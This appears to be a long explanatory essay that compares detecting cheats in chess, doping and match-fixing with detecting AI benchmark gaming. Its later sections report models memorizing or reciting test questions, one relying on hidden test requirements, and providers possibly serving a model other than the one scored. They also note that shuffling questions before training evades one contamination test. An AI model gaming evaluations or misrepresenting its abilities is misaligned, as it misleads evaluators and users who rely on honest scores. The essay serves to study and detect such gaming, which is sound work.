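FIDE says the odds that a player who exceeds its online threshold cheated are about 1,000 to 1, and that the odds are similar for its in-person threshold. The in-person figure seems too high. Among 100,000 in-person players, 10 to 20 would be cheats and, on average, 0.03 honest players would score above the threshold of 5.00. The odds are therefore between 350 and 700 to 1 if every cheat scores that high, and between 35 and 70 to 1 if only one in ten does. The lower range corresponds to a probability of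 97% or 98%, which is still strong evidence but is below the 99% that FIDE treats as the minimum for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof in sports arbitration.

And many cheats probably don't score that high. Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 250 moves in a tournament and, for simplicity, each has a 50% chance of matching the engine. We would expect 125 matches, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the player performs like a world champion and matches 61% of the time, z is only about 3.5. A cheat who copies every move could pass 5.00 in a single game of 30 moves. Two good moves can easily win a game, but someone who takes two hints per game over nine games would gain only about 9 engine matches, or little more than one standard deviation.

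The false alarm rate of Regan's method is better established than its detection rate. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describes millions of randomised trials with artificial "Frankenstein Players", run to check that honest scores follow the bell curve. There are far fewer confirmed cheats on which to test the detection rate, just as there are few confirmed fixed matches on which to test betting alerts.

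Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, criticise the method for ignoring the order of events. A cheat who uses an engine in the hardest positions and plays carelessly in easy ones can still match the engine's moves a normal number of times overall. Their alternative checks whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult. They also address a problem similar to optional stopping. If officials recalculate a z-score after every round, an honest player gets many chances to exceed the threshold. Turk and Polson instead use a running score that has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 for an honest player, however often officials check it. In simulated games, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats but almost none of the subtle ones, and its performance on real cheats is unknown.

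Ivan Tetimov's case was one of the first two in which FIDE considered statistical evidence. Tetimov, a Bulgarian rated 2158, scored eight points from nine games at a tournament in Benidorm in 2014. Arbiters saw him hold his thumb over his left ear for two hours during the ninth game. He let them look in his right ear with a torch but refused to let them check the left. He later said that he hadn't understood the consequences of refusing, that he had been denied a witness of his choice, and that he felt offended. Regan calculated a provisional z-score of 4.71, or odds of more than 800,000 to 1 against such a result in honest play. In 2017, after also hearing an independent mathematician, the commission banned Tetimov for two years. It wrote that without the statistics, it might not have been certain enough to convict. Under the 2024 rules, 4.71 would not have been enough by itself for an in-person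 game, but it would still count alongside the evidence about his ear.

A normal score doesn't prove innocence either. After Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to Hans Niemann in St. Louis in 2022 and cast suspicion on him, Regan examined Niemann's recent games and found the play within the expected range for his rating. According to Time, Regan was not exonerating Niemann. He also largely endorsed a separate Chess.com report, which dealt mainly with cheating in online games.

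Regan's method needs hundreds of moves from the player, a rating that reflects the player's honest strength, and a huge set of other players' games to show what is normal at that rating. The official ratings of young players who improve quickly lag behind their play, so Regan has had to add an estimated growth curve for them.

### A personal range for blood

Some forms of doping are hard to detect directly, such as a transfusion of the athlete's own blood. Since 2009, the World Anti-Doping Agency has therefore had rules for an athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's test values over time. Officials look for changes that the body is unlikely to have produced by itself. One of the main values combines haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, with reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells:

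$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{haemoglobin (g/L)} - 60\sqrt{\text{reticulocytes (\%)}}$$

A transfusion raises haemoglobin, and the body responds by making fewer new red blood cells. If an athlete's haemoglobin rose from 150 to 165 g/L and the share of new red cells fell from 1% to 0.4%, the OFF-score, which combines the two measures, would rise from 90 to 127.

For a new athlete, the software starts with the range found among athletes generally, then moves and narrows it with each sample. In simplified form, after n samples with an average of x̄, the expected next value and the 99% range around it are

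$$w\bar{x} + (1-w)\,m \;\pm\; 2.58\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (1-w)\,\tau^2}, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here m is the average for all athletes, τ is how much athletes differ from each other, and σ is how much one athlete varies from sample to sample. Suppose that for haemoglobin m is 148 g/L, τ is 8 and σ is 5. The first sample can lie between 124 and 172 without raising an alert. If an athlete's first five samples average 140, the range for the sixth is 127 to 155, so a reading of 160 would raise an alert on the sixth sample but not on the first.

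By design, about 1% of samples from clean athletes fall outside the range. With ten samples each, about one clean athlete in ten would set off at least one alert, so an alert alone can't justify a ban. An expert reviews the record without knowing the athlete's name and considers explanations such as altitude training, illness or a badly handled sample. If doping looks likely, two more experts review it. Officials bring a case only if all three agree, and the athlete can offer an explanation first. As with chess, nobody knows how many cheats get through. Small, regular doses may keep the values within range, and an athlete who was already doping when the first samples were taken has a false baseline.

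In 2009, the International Skating Union banned the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein for two years without a positive drug test. At a championship that February, her reticulocytes had measured about 3.5%, above the union's limit of 2.4%. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban, which she has contested for years. Blood specialists later diagnosed an inherited disorder that can raise this value, and in 2015 a panel appointed by Germany's Olympic confederation concluded that her blood values did not prove doping. Her case came shortly before the passport rules took effect, but those rules have the same weakness, because a value that is very rare among healthy people can be normal for someone with an undiagnosed condition.

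The passport works because a healthy adult's blood changes slowly and officials can take another sample next month. A lab's results have no such stable baseline, because each model is supposed to be better than the last. A lab that releases four models a year also has too few launches to analyze. Even an effect as big as the one in sumo, with 75% wins instead of 50%, would take more than twenty launches, or over five years, to detect reliably. Evaluators could pool launches from many labs around a known threshold such as first place, or compare one model's results across several benchmarks, but they would then need an honest comparison group.

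## How often do sports alerts lead to sanctions?

Nobody knows the true rate. For 2025, Sportradar reported 1,116 suspicious matches and 125 sanctions, while IBIA reported 300 alerts and sanctions on 24 players, officials and teams. Dividing sanctions by alerts gives 11% and 8%, but many of the sanctions probably concern matches from earlier years, because an alert can take a long time to lead to a sanction. The Albanian football club Skënderbeu, for example, went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) three times over matches it was accused of fixing.

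### A rule written after AC Milan

UEFA could act against Skënderbeu only because an earlier case had embarrassed it. In 2006, Italian police uncovered a network of club managers and refereeing officials who had tried to influence matches in Italy's top league. The Italian federation deducted 30 points from AC Milan, but the club still qualified for the Champions League. UEFA had no good ground under its rules to refuse entry, and Milan went on to win the competition.

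García, in *UEFA's betting fraud detection system*, describes the two-stage procedure that UEFA's members approved in January 2007. UEFA can first exclude a club for one season if the club was directly or indirectly involved in fixing. This is meant to protect the competition and doesn't count as a punishment, so UEFA needn't prove that the club was to blame. It can then open disciplinary proceedings, which may end in a much longer ban. García was UEFA's head of discipline and argued its case against Skënderbeu, so he is well informed but not neutral.

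By 2016, UEFA's monitoring system covered about 32,000 matches a season and had produced more than 50 reports on Skënderbeu, far more than on any other club. That June, UEFA excluded Skënderbeu from the next season's Champions League, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed the club's appeal in July.

The arbitrators examined only four of the matches, all in European competitions in 2015, against Crusaders, Dinamo Zagreb, Sporting and Lokomotiv Moscow. They left out the domestic matches to avoid prejudging a later disciplinary case. In all four, the odds moved away from the calculated odds near the end, when it was already clear whether Skënderbeu would win the tie. At that stage, a fixer can use late goals to decide bets on the number of goals without changing who goes through.

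CAS (2018) later wrote that UEFA excluded the club after finding more than 50 manipulated matches. The panel's finding in the 2016 award was narrower. After studying the four matches, it found the betting pattern convincing evidence that the club was "at least indirectly involved" in fixing.

### Why the odds were not enough

UEFA had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard lies between the balance of probability (more likely than not) and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. CAS panels also expect stronger evidence for more serious accusations. They don't attach a percentage to the standard, unlike FIDE, which uses 99%. They accept weaker proof than a criminal court would partly because fixers try to leave no trail and sports bodies can't tap their phones.

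Skënderbeu argued that the betting reports only raised an alarm and couldn't prove a fix or establish who was responsible without outside evidence. The panel partly agreed. It considered a mathematical flag unreliable by itself, because a computer can detect abnormal odds but can't explain them. Even when analysts find no normal explanation, somebody may have bet heavily for a reason they missed. The panel therefore required "other, different and external elements" pointing towards a fix.

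It found several pieces of evidence that supported the alert. Players had behaved suspiciously on the pitch, an opponent had voiced suspicions after a match, and the club had a habit of conceding late goals once the tie was decided. The Hong Kong Jockey Club, a large bookmaker, had also stopped taking live bets on Skënderbeu before the end of a game. The bookmaker may have been reacting to the same betting that set off the alert, so its decision is weaker corroboration than the players' behaviour and the opponent's suspicions, which don't come from the betting market.

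Sportradar required at least three analysts to agree before it escalated a match. The panel compared this with the expert review in the athlete biological passport. The comparison is reasonable, but the passport's first reviewer doesn't know the athlete's name, while a betting analyst has to know the teams to check their form and what was at stake for them. An analyst who knows that a club already has 50 reports may be quicker to suspect that its next odd match was fixed. Three analysts who share an employer, a method and data can also make the same mistake.

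Skënderbeu objected that the analysts were anonymous. This is a serious objection, because a club can't question anonymous experts or check their qualifications and conflicts of interest. But there were good reasons for secrecy. The Associated Press's *Court upholds Albanian club's 10-year UEFA ban for fixing* reports that UEFA's own staff received death threats during the investigation. A tribunal could deal with both problems by learning the analysts' names and questioning them in private.

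The large number of reports rules out bad luck. Suppose one honest match in 1,000 produced a false report and the club played 300 matches over six seasons. It could expect

$$300 \times 0.001 = 0.3$$

false reports, so more than 50 could not be a coincidence. But the reports could share a cause other than fixing by the club. Bookmakers might misprice Albanian football every week, or a few players might fix matches without telling the management. The first possibility would clear everyone, and the second would clear the management but not the players. Counting more alerts wouldn't separate these explanations, which is why the panel needed evidence from elsewhere.

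### The next two awards

After UEFA's success, the Albanian football association opened its own case. In June 2017, it took away Skënderbeu's 2015–16 league title, deducted 12 points and fined the club 2 million lek (about €15,000 at the time). CAS set aside all three sanctions in April 2018 because the association's rules gave no proper legal basis for them.

CAS stressed that it did not dispute the evidence and called UEFA's betting reports a valuable tool. But it said it hadn't needed to examine them in detail, so its praise is weak evidence that they are accurate. The club still won, because the Albanian association had relied on rules that didn't cover the conduct it wanted to punish. The association couldn't fix this by changing the rules afterwards, because new rules generally don't apply to earlier conduct, as the headnotes in Football Legal's *CAS 2018/A/5734 KS Skënderbeu v. UEFA*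 (2019) state.

In 2018, at the second stage of UEFA's procedure, its disciplinary body excluded Skënderbeu from European competitions for ten years and fined it €1 million. The ban was the longest UEFA had imposed on a club for betting-related fixing. CAS upheld both penalties in July 2019. Its panel was comfortably satisfied that the club was responsible for match-fixing, a stronger finding than the 2016 finding of indirect involvement. Skënderbeu then appealed to Switzerland's highest court, which rejected all its arguments and, according to UEFA, found the two-stage procedure fully justified.

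The 2019 award came nearly four years after the match against Crusaders, even though the case had dozens of reports and a well-funded prosecutor. A count for 2019 would include one sanctioned club but no alerts for the matches that led to its ban.

### Setting alerts beside sanctions

The next table gives the yearly totals. The 2025 figures for IBIA come from its *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025*, and the 2024 numbers of corrupted matches and sanctions come from Sports Betting Operator's *IBIA publishes 2024 Sports Betting Integrity Report*.

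| | Sportradar, 2024 | Sportradar, 2025 | IBIA, 2024 | IBIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious matches or alerts | 1,128 | 1,116 | 232 | 300 |
| Matches proven corrupt | Not given | Not given | 33 | 54 |
| Sanctions | 104 | 125 | 17 | 24 |
| Sanctions divided by alerts | 9% | 11% | 7% | 8% |

The last row is not a conversion rate, partly because sanctions come some time after alerts. IBIA's figure counts sanctions announced in 2025, whenever the matches took place. Suppose that exactly 10% of alerts led to a sanction two years later. IBIA's 187 alerts from 2023 would then produce about 19 sanctions in 2025, and dividing these by the 300 alerts from 2025 would give 6%. The ratio would be too low only because the number of alerts had grown, which IBIA attributes to wider monitoring and better analysis. Alert counts can also change after they are first reported, as when IBIA raised its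 2024 count from 219 to 232.

Alerts and sanctions are also counted in different units, because an alert concerns an event and a sanction falls on a person or a team. One tennis player may fix twenty matches, and one fixed football match may involve six players. IBIA's 24 sanctions fell on 16 players, 6 tennis umpires and 2 teams.

It is also unclear how many of the cases began with an alert. IBIA says its data helped prove 54 matches corrupt, and Sportradar counts sanctions it "supported". Either organisation could have supplied betting records after an informant or the police had already identified a match. The sanction would then count towards that organisation's total even if its monitoring had missed the fix.

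Sports bodies also punish offences other than fixing. INTERPOL's *Bi-Weekly Bulletin* (2025) reports that three tennis players were suspended for 21 months to eight years. Their violations included betting on matches and failing to cooperate with investigators. Another 2025 issue lists failure to report corruption among the offences of four more players. A player who refuses to hand over a phone may receive a long ban without proof that a match was fixed.

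For some alerts, there is no obvious authority to act. In 2025, 29 of IBIA's 74 tennis alerts and all 34 of its table tennis alerts came from outside the main tours and the international federation's competitions. These 63 alerts made up a fifth of IBIA's total.

The differences between sports are much larger than those between years. Tennis produced 25% of IBIA's alerts but 16 of the 24 sanctions, while football produced 37% of the alerts and only 3 sanctions. Part of the gap is probably due to tennis having a specialised integrity agency with strong powers over players and officials. However, a single ring of umpires could account for six of the cases.

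In Sportradar's figures for 2025, Europe had 385 suspicious matches and 90 of the world's 125 sanctions. That is 23 sanctions per 100 suspicious matches, compared with 5 per 100 in the rest of the world. Using the number of suspicious matches from 2024 instead gives 20 and 5, so a one-year delay between alerts and sanctions doesn't explain the difference. A single large European case might explain it. If not, what happens to an alert seems to depend heavily on who receives it.

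To calculate a real conversion rate, a firm would have to track every alert from one year, say 2020, and report how many led to a proven fix, how many had an innocent explanation, how many were dropped because investigators lacked evidence or authority, and how many were still open. Without this breakdown, a low ratio of sanctions to alerts could mean either that most alerts are false or that most fixers get away with it, and these problems would call for opposite remedies.

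### What started the American cases

Prosecutors in the United States have recently brought several cases against professional players. In the latest, on 7 December 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase of conspiring with gamblers by deliberately throwing certain pitches outside the strike zone. The jury convicted his Cleveland teammate Luis Ortiz of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges (Neumeister, 2026, *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*). Both await sentencing.

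This case began in the summer of 2025, when a monitoring firm warned bookmakers about unusual bets that particular pitches by Ortiz would miss the strike zone. Baseball's investigators and federal prosecutors followed up, and the indictment relied heavily on messages between the pitchers and the gamblers. According to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), prosecutors said that gamblers made at least $460,000. They also said that Clase's scheme began in 2023, so it had apparently run for about two years before the alert exposed it.

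In 2024, bookmakers noticed large bets that the basketball player Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors would have a poor game. He had left two games early, claiming illness or injury. The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life that April. In July he pleaded guilty to a federal conspiracy charge and admitted that he had left the games early to clear gambling debts.

The case of another NBA player, Terry Rozier, began with a similar alert but moved much more slowly. Bookmakers reported unusual bets on his performance in a March 2023 game, which he left after less than ten minutes, citing a foot injury. Rozier gave the league his phone and sat for an interview, and its investigation found too little evidence of a breach. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, alleging that he had told a friend beforehand that he would leave early. Rozier pleaded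 not guilty.

A count of alert outcomes in 2024 would have listed Rozier's as a false alarm because the NBA had not found proof of wrongdoing, but whether it was one is now a question for the court. Federal investigators could subpoena records from his associates, over whom the NBA had no authority.

Three prominent cases can't show how often investigations begin with betting data. Many US states require bookmakers to report suspicious bets, and the resulting cases attract a lot of press. But police work, including wiretaps, uncovered the Italian scandal involving AC Milan, which had little to do with betting.

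### Contracts, phones and criminal law

Sports bodies get most of their power from consent. A player or club that enters a competition agrees to its rules, including the jurisdiction of its tribunals. In professional tennis, the rules require players to report any corrupt approach, answer investigators' questions and hand over their phones on request. Refusal is itself an offence, so a player can't gain much by destroying the evidence. Without this duty, a sports body would often have a suspicious betting pattern but no way to investigate it further.

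A federation's authority rests on consent, so it doesn't extend to outsiders. A federation can ban a goalkeeper, but it has no authority over the gambler who paid him. It needs the police to obtain the gambler's bank records, and the police need a law against what happened. Clase's four charges covered two kinds of fraud conspiracy, bribery in sport and money laundering.

The Council of Europe's Macolin Convention, which opened for signature in 2014 and took effect in 2019, is the main treaty on the manipulation of sports competitions. Countries that join must criminalize manipulation that involves coercion, corruption or fraud, and set up national platforms where police, regulators, sports bodies and bookmakers share information. The treaty's definition of manipulation covers the course of a competition as well as the result, so fixing a single pitch or corner kick counts. The undue advantage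 sought doesn't have to come from betting, so the definition also covers a match that two clubs arrange to avoid relegation.

The convention binds governments but not federations, so a country can have excellent criminal laws while its football association lacks a valid rule for taking away a title, which was the problem in Albania.

### Do sanctions deter fixers?

Sportradar recorded 66 fewer suspicious matches in Europe in 2025 than in 2024, the second decline in a row, and credits tougher sanctions and wider adoption of the Macolin Convention. However, suspicious matches rose by 43 in Africa, 41 in North and Central America and 36 in Asia, which Sportradar interprets as criminals moving to places with weaker defences. If that's right, the European sanctions moved a good deal of fixing elsewhere and prevented less than the European figures suggest.

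IBIA's data show the opposite trend, even within Europe. Its European alerts rose 28%, from 81 in 2024 to 104 in 2025, while Sportradar's suspicious matches there fell 15%. In South America, IBIA's alerts rose from 20 to 44 over the same period, while Sportradar recorded 64 fewer cases. Both sets of figures may be accurate, but a fall in one supplier's figures is poor evidence of deterrence when the other's rose.

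Fewer alerts could also mean that fixers have become better at hiding. When a sanction relies on published betting evidence, other fixers learn which markets to avoid.

In theory, a bribe of size G tempts a player who expects to lose L if caught, as long as

$$G > p \times L$$

where p is the player's own estimate of the chance of being caught. A tennis player who earns little and would lose $50,000 from a ban should refuse a $5,000 bribe only if that chance is above 10%. Raising the penalty does little for such players because they have so little to lose, so sports bodies have to raise the chance of detection.

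Clase doesn't fit this calculation. He had a five-year contract worth $20 million, and prosecutors described payments of several thousand dollars for a pitch. If he still had $5 million to lose, a $5,000 payment made sense only if he put the risk of losing it below 1 in 1,000. He may have thought nobody would notice one bad pitch, or he may not have thought about it in these terms. His conviction also weakens the argument, made in the debate over point shaving, that well-paid professionals have too much to lose to take modest bribes.

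The best evidence for deterrence is still Duggan and Levitt's sumo study, in which the suspicious extra wins disappeared while the media were reporting on match-rigging and returned once the attention faded. This suggests that the fear of being watched can deter manipulation even before anyone is punished, but that the scrutiny has to continue.

Sports bodies can also make a fix less profitable. In November 2025, after the indictment of Clase and Ortiz, Major League Baseball and the main American bookmakers agreed to limit bets on individual pitches to $200 and to exclude them from combined bets with bigger payouts. A limit like this reduces the profit from a fixed pitch even if no one detects the fix, although gamblers can get around it by opening more accounts or using bookmakers outside the agreement.

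## How could evaluators detect scores shaped for the test?

An evaluator can compare a model's score with a second result that the provider had less chance to shape, and treat a gap between the two as an alert. As with the basketball margins, the hard part is ruling out innocent reasons for the gap. The personal baselines that expose some cheats in chess and endurance sport don't suit AI labs, because labs launch too few models and improve them too quickly.

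### Benchmarks that labs advertise and benchmarks they don't

If labs tune their models for the benchmarks in their launch announcements, the models should look better on those than on benchmarks that labs ignore. Raw percentages can't show this, because some benchmarks are harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on a common scale with a formula much like the one behind the Arena score, except that the model's opponent is a benchmark:

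$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 50%, and a model with a capability of 2.7 should score about 65%. The estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

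To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large labs had ever reported its own model's score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, since unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, and compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, including one benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress.

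A permutation test checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. For each shared benchmark, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times and measured the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so they found no significant evidence that labs optimize for benchmarks or report them selectively.

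This is only weak evidence that labs don't tailor their models to the test. The paper doesn't report the power of its statistical test, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the observed gap would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The statistical test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so tailoring could have reordered the whole top ten without being detected.

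The test also averages over all the models. If one lab in eight gained 0.4 units by tailoring and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by only 0.05. The researchers avoided systems heavily optimized for a single benchmark, which makes sense for measuring progress but excludes some of the systems most likely to have been tailored. Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, paid for the study and employs two of the researchers.

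Honest specialization can cause false alarms. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did well on GeoBench. A lab that works hard on coding will report coding benchmarks, and its customers benefit from the work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that can help narrow this down by checking whether scores become inflated after a benchmark's release, relative to other benchmarks. Unpublished coding problems offer another check, because better coding in general should raise scores on them too.

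### A newly written twin

An evaluator can also write a new version of a public benchmark, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has memorized the public questions should do worse on the new version. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 study that did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% higher on the original than on the new version.

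The gaps in recent coding results are larger. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two Chinese models scored lower on the changed tasks than on the originals. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

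An extra requirement can make a task harder, so the drops may not be a sign of tailoring. The two models lost similar amounts, 13 and 16 points, as one would expect if the new tasks were simply harder for all models. A model trained before DeepSWE existed would be a good control. If it also lost 13 points, the drops would not be evidence of tailoring.

Even a very large drop in scores can reflect a real limitation of the models and not be evidence of cheating. For their own benchmark, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems that the best models solved perfectly in Python. When the same models had to solve the same problems in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, the best result was 11%. Scores fell by at least 89 points because the models had hardly practised writing in those languages.

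Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to make a fairer comparison by pairing tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other bug fixes from the same software projects, matched for date, length and complexity. The models read a description of each bug and named up to three files that might need changing. The researchers dropped any pair in which a description named the file, which cut the sample from 199 pairs to about 100. GPT-4.1 found a correct file in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones.

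The 95% interval for that 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. A test would need roughly 350 pairs to detect a true 10-point gap 80% of the time. If half the pairs had to be dropped again, all 500 tasks in the benchmark would yield only about 250, so a careful twin test can need more questions than the benchmark contains.

### Traces of memorized questions

Other tests look for the memorized text itself. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used the order of the questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text. If a benchmark's questions are in random order, a model that has never seen them should find the published order no more probable than any other. The researchers divided the questions into blocks and calculated for each block

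$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

If the average of these differences is clearly above zero, the model has probably seen the file. To check this method, researchers trained a small model on data in which they had planted ten test sets. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. It became reasonably reliable at about four copies.

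*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that even one copy of a mathematics test set in the training data let small models do better than the estimated limit for unlimited training on clean data. Those models had at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in today's large models is uncertain.

When Oren and colleagues examined popular open models, they found little contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on one set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given that they ran about thirty tests. False alarms occur if the published order isn't random, for example because similar questions are grouped together. The researchers suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files were not in random order, partly because the test flagged models that could not have seen them. A provider could evade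 the test just by shuffling the questions before training.

Sometimes a model's output shows more directly that it was trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave base models, which have had only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the benchmark's next questions in order, including the correct answers and a typo from the original ("examble"). It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

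Reciting benchmark text that was nowhere in the input is very strong evidence of exposure to it. One benchmark, WinoGrande, produced apparent false alarms. All four models tested seemed to recite 13% to 14% of it, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can construct one from the other.

How much the memorized questions raised the score is much less clear. When the researchers rescored all four models with every recited question marked wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last. But a model may well be able to solve a question it has also memorized. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on the questions it didn't recite, calculated from the published percentages.

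| Benchmark | Recited by ERNIE | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

On GSM8K, the model did only about 6 points better on the questions it recited than on the rest. It may have memorized some of the others without reciting them, so the small gap doesn't show that the leak was harmless. The adjusted scores are best understood as a penalty, and measuring the model's real ability would require new questions.

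A related sign appears in agent benchmarks, where a model works through a task on a computer and hidden tests check the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one task, a harmonization in the style of Bach, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests check. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since many textbooks give the usual ranges of choir voices. A better check is to edit a task so that it contradicts the hidden rule. When an earlier audit described in the paper did this, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

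A simpler approach is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models correctly guessed the missing parts more often in older benchmarks than in newly generated ones. The models also guessed some missing parts of the new questions, probably from patterns in the answer options, so their success rate on new questions is a useful estimate of the test's false alarm rate.

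### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. One of the two reasons given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is that some tasks were flawed. Software engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If the others are sound, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

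The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't, along with the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to try to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

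GPT-5 had the official answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI had another AI model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. The tasks also come from public software projects, and a model trained on a project's history could reproduce the fix without having been trained on the benchmark. The evidence is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that any lab deliberately trained on the test.

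As the 31 solved tasks suggest, an evaluator could set a trap by planting a few tasks that nobody can pass without knowing the hidden tests. A model without that knowledge should fail nearly all of them, so even a handful of passes would be a warning sign.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a model may guess what the other tests require, but memory of the tasks could also explain some of these passes.

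### Is the public model the one that was scored?

Users could tell the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick apart by their style, but a statistical test could find a less obvious difference between a submitted model and the public one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to two services many times and compare the answers. They measure the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which the same token, or piece of a word, appears. If s is the average similarity, the distance between services A and B is

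$$d = s_{AA} + s_{BB} - 2\,s_{AB}$$

Suppose two answers from the same service agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different services agree at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both services ran the same model, the distance should be close to 0. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the researchers can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate it many times.

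With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test typically caught 77% of altered models at a 5% false alarm rate. The alterations included compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. The test also caught a model more than half the time after brief extra training on 1,000 examples, the kind of training that would separate a version tuned to please voters from the public one.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each check cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 services, when chance alone would produce one or two. The nine were outside companies hosting models that Meta had published, so the result doesn't show how often labs submit one model to a leaderboard and serve another.

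Newer tests need similarly little data. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that 250 requests were enough on average to tell 16 models apart, including closely related ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the pattern of their one-token answers, which works because models asked for something random give some answers more often than others. In a survey of eleven resellers, *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 services. Ten of those 12 were advertised as one of two expensive Claude models, which resellers have an obvious motive to replace with something cheaper.

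False alarms are a serious problem because a model's name doesn't identify a fixed piece of software. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest company may run a model differently from the auditor, and that a test with a single reference copy would mistake this difference for substitution. Even a busy server can change the output. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), repeated rankings by an AI judge agreed about 99% of the time on a quiet private server, but only 74% to 88% of the time on shared commercial ones. On one model, heavy load alone reproduced instability of that size.

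An evaluator can allow for this by sampling the submitted model on several days and raising an alert only if the public model differs from it by more than the submitted model varies from day to day. Arena is well placed to do this because it already has thousands of answers from each submitted model. It should use ordinary visitors' prompts, because a provider that recognizes the audit could send those requests to the better version.

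Swapping only some of the answers is harder to detect. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the distance d falls to about a hundredth of its value for a full swap, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. A large distance also doesn't show which model is better, so the evaluator would have to score the public version too before concluding that the published score was too high.

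### Holding back part of the test

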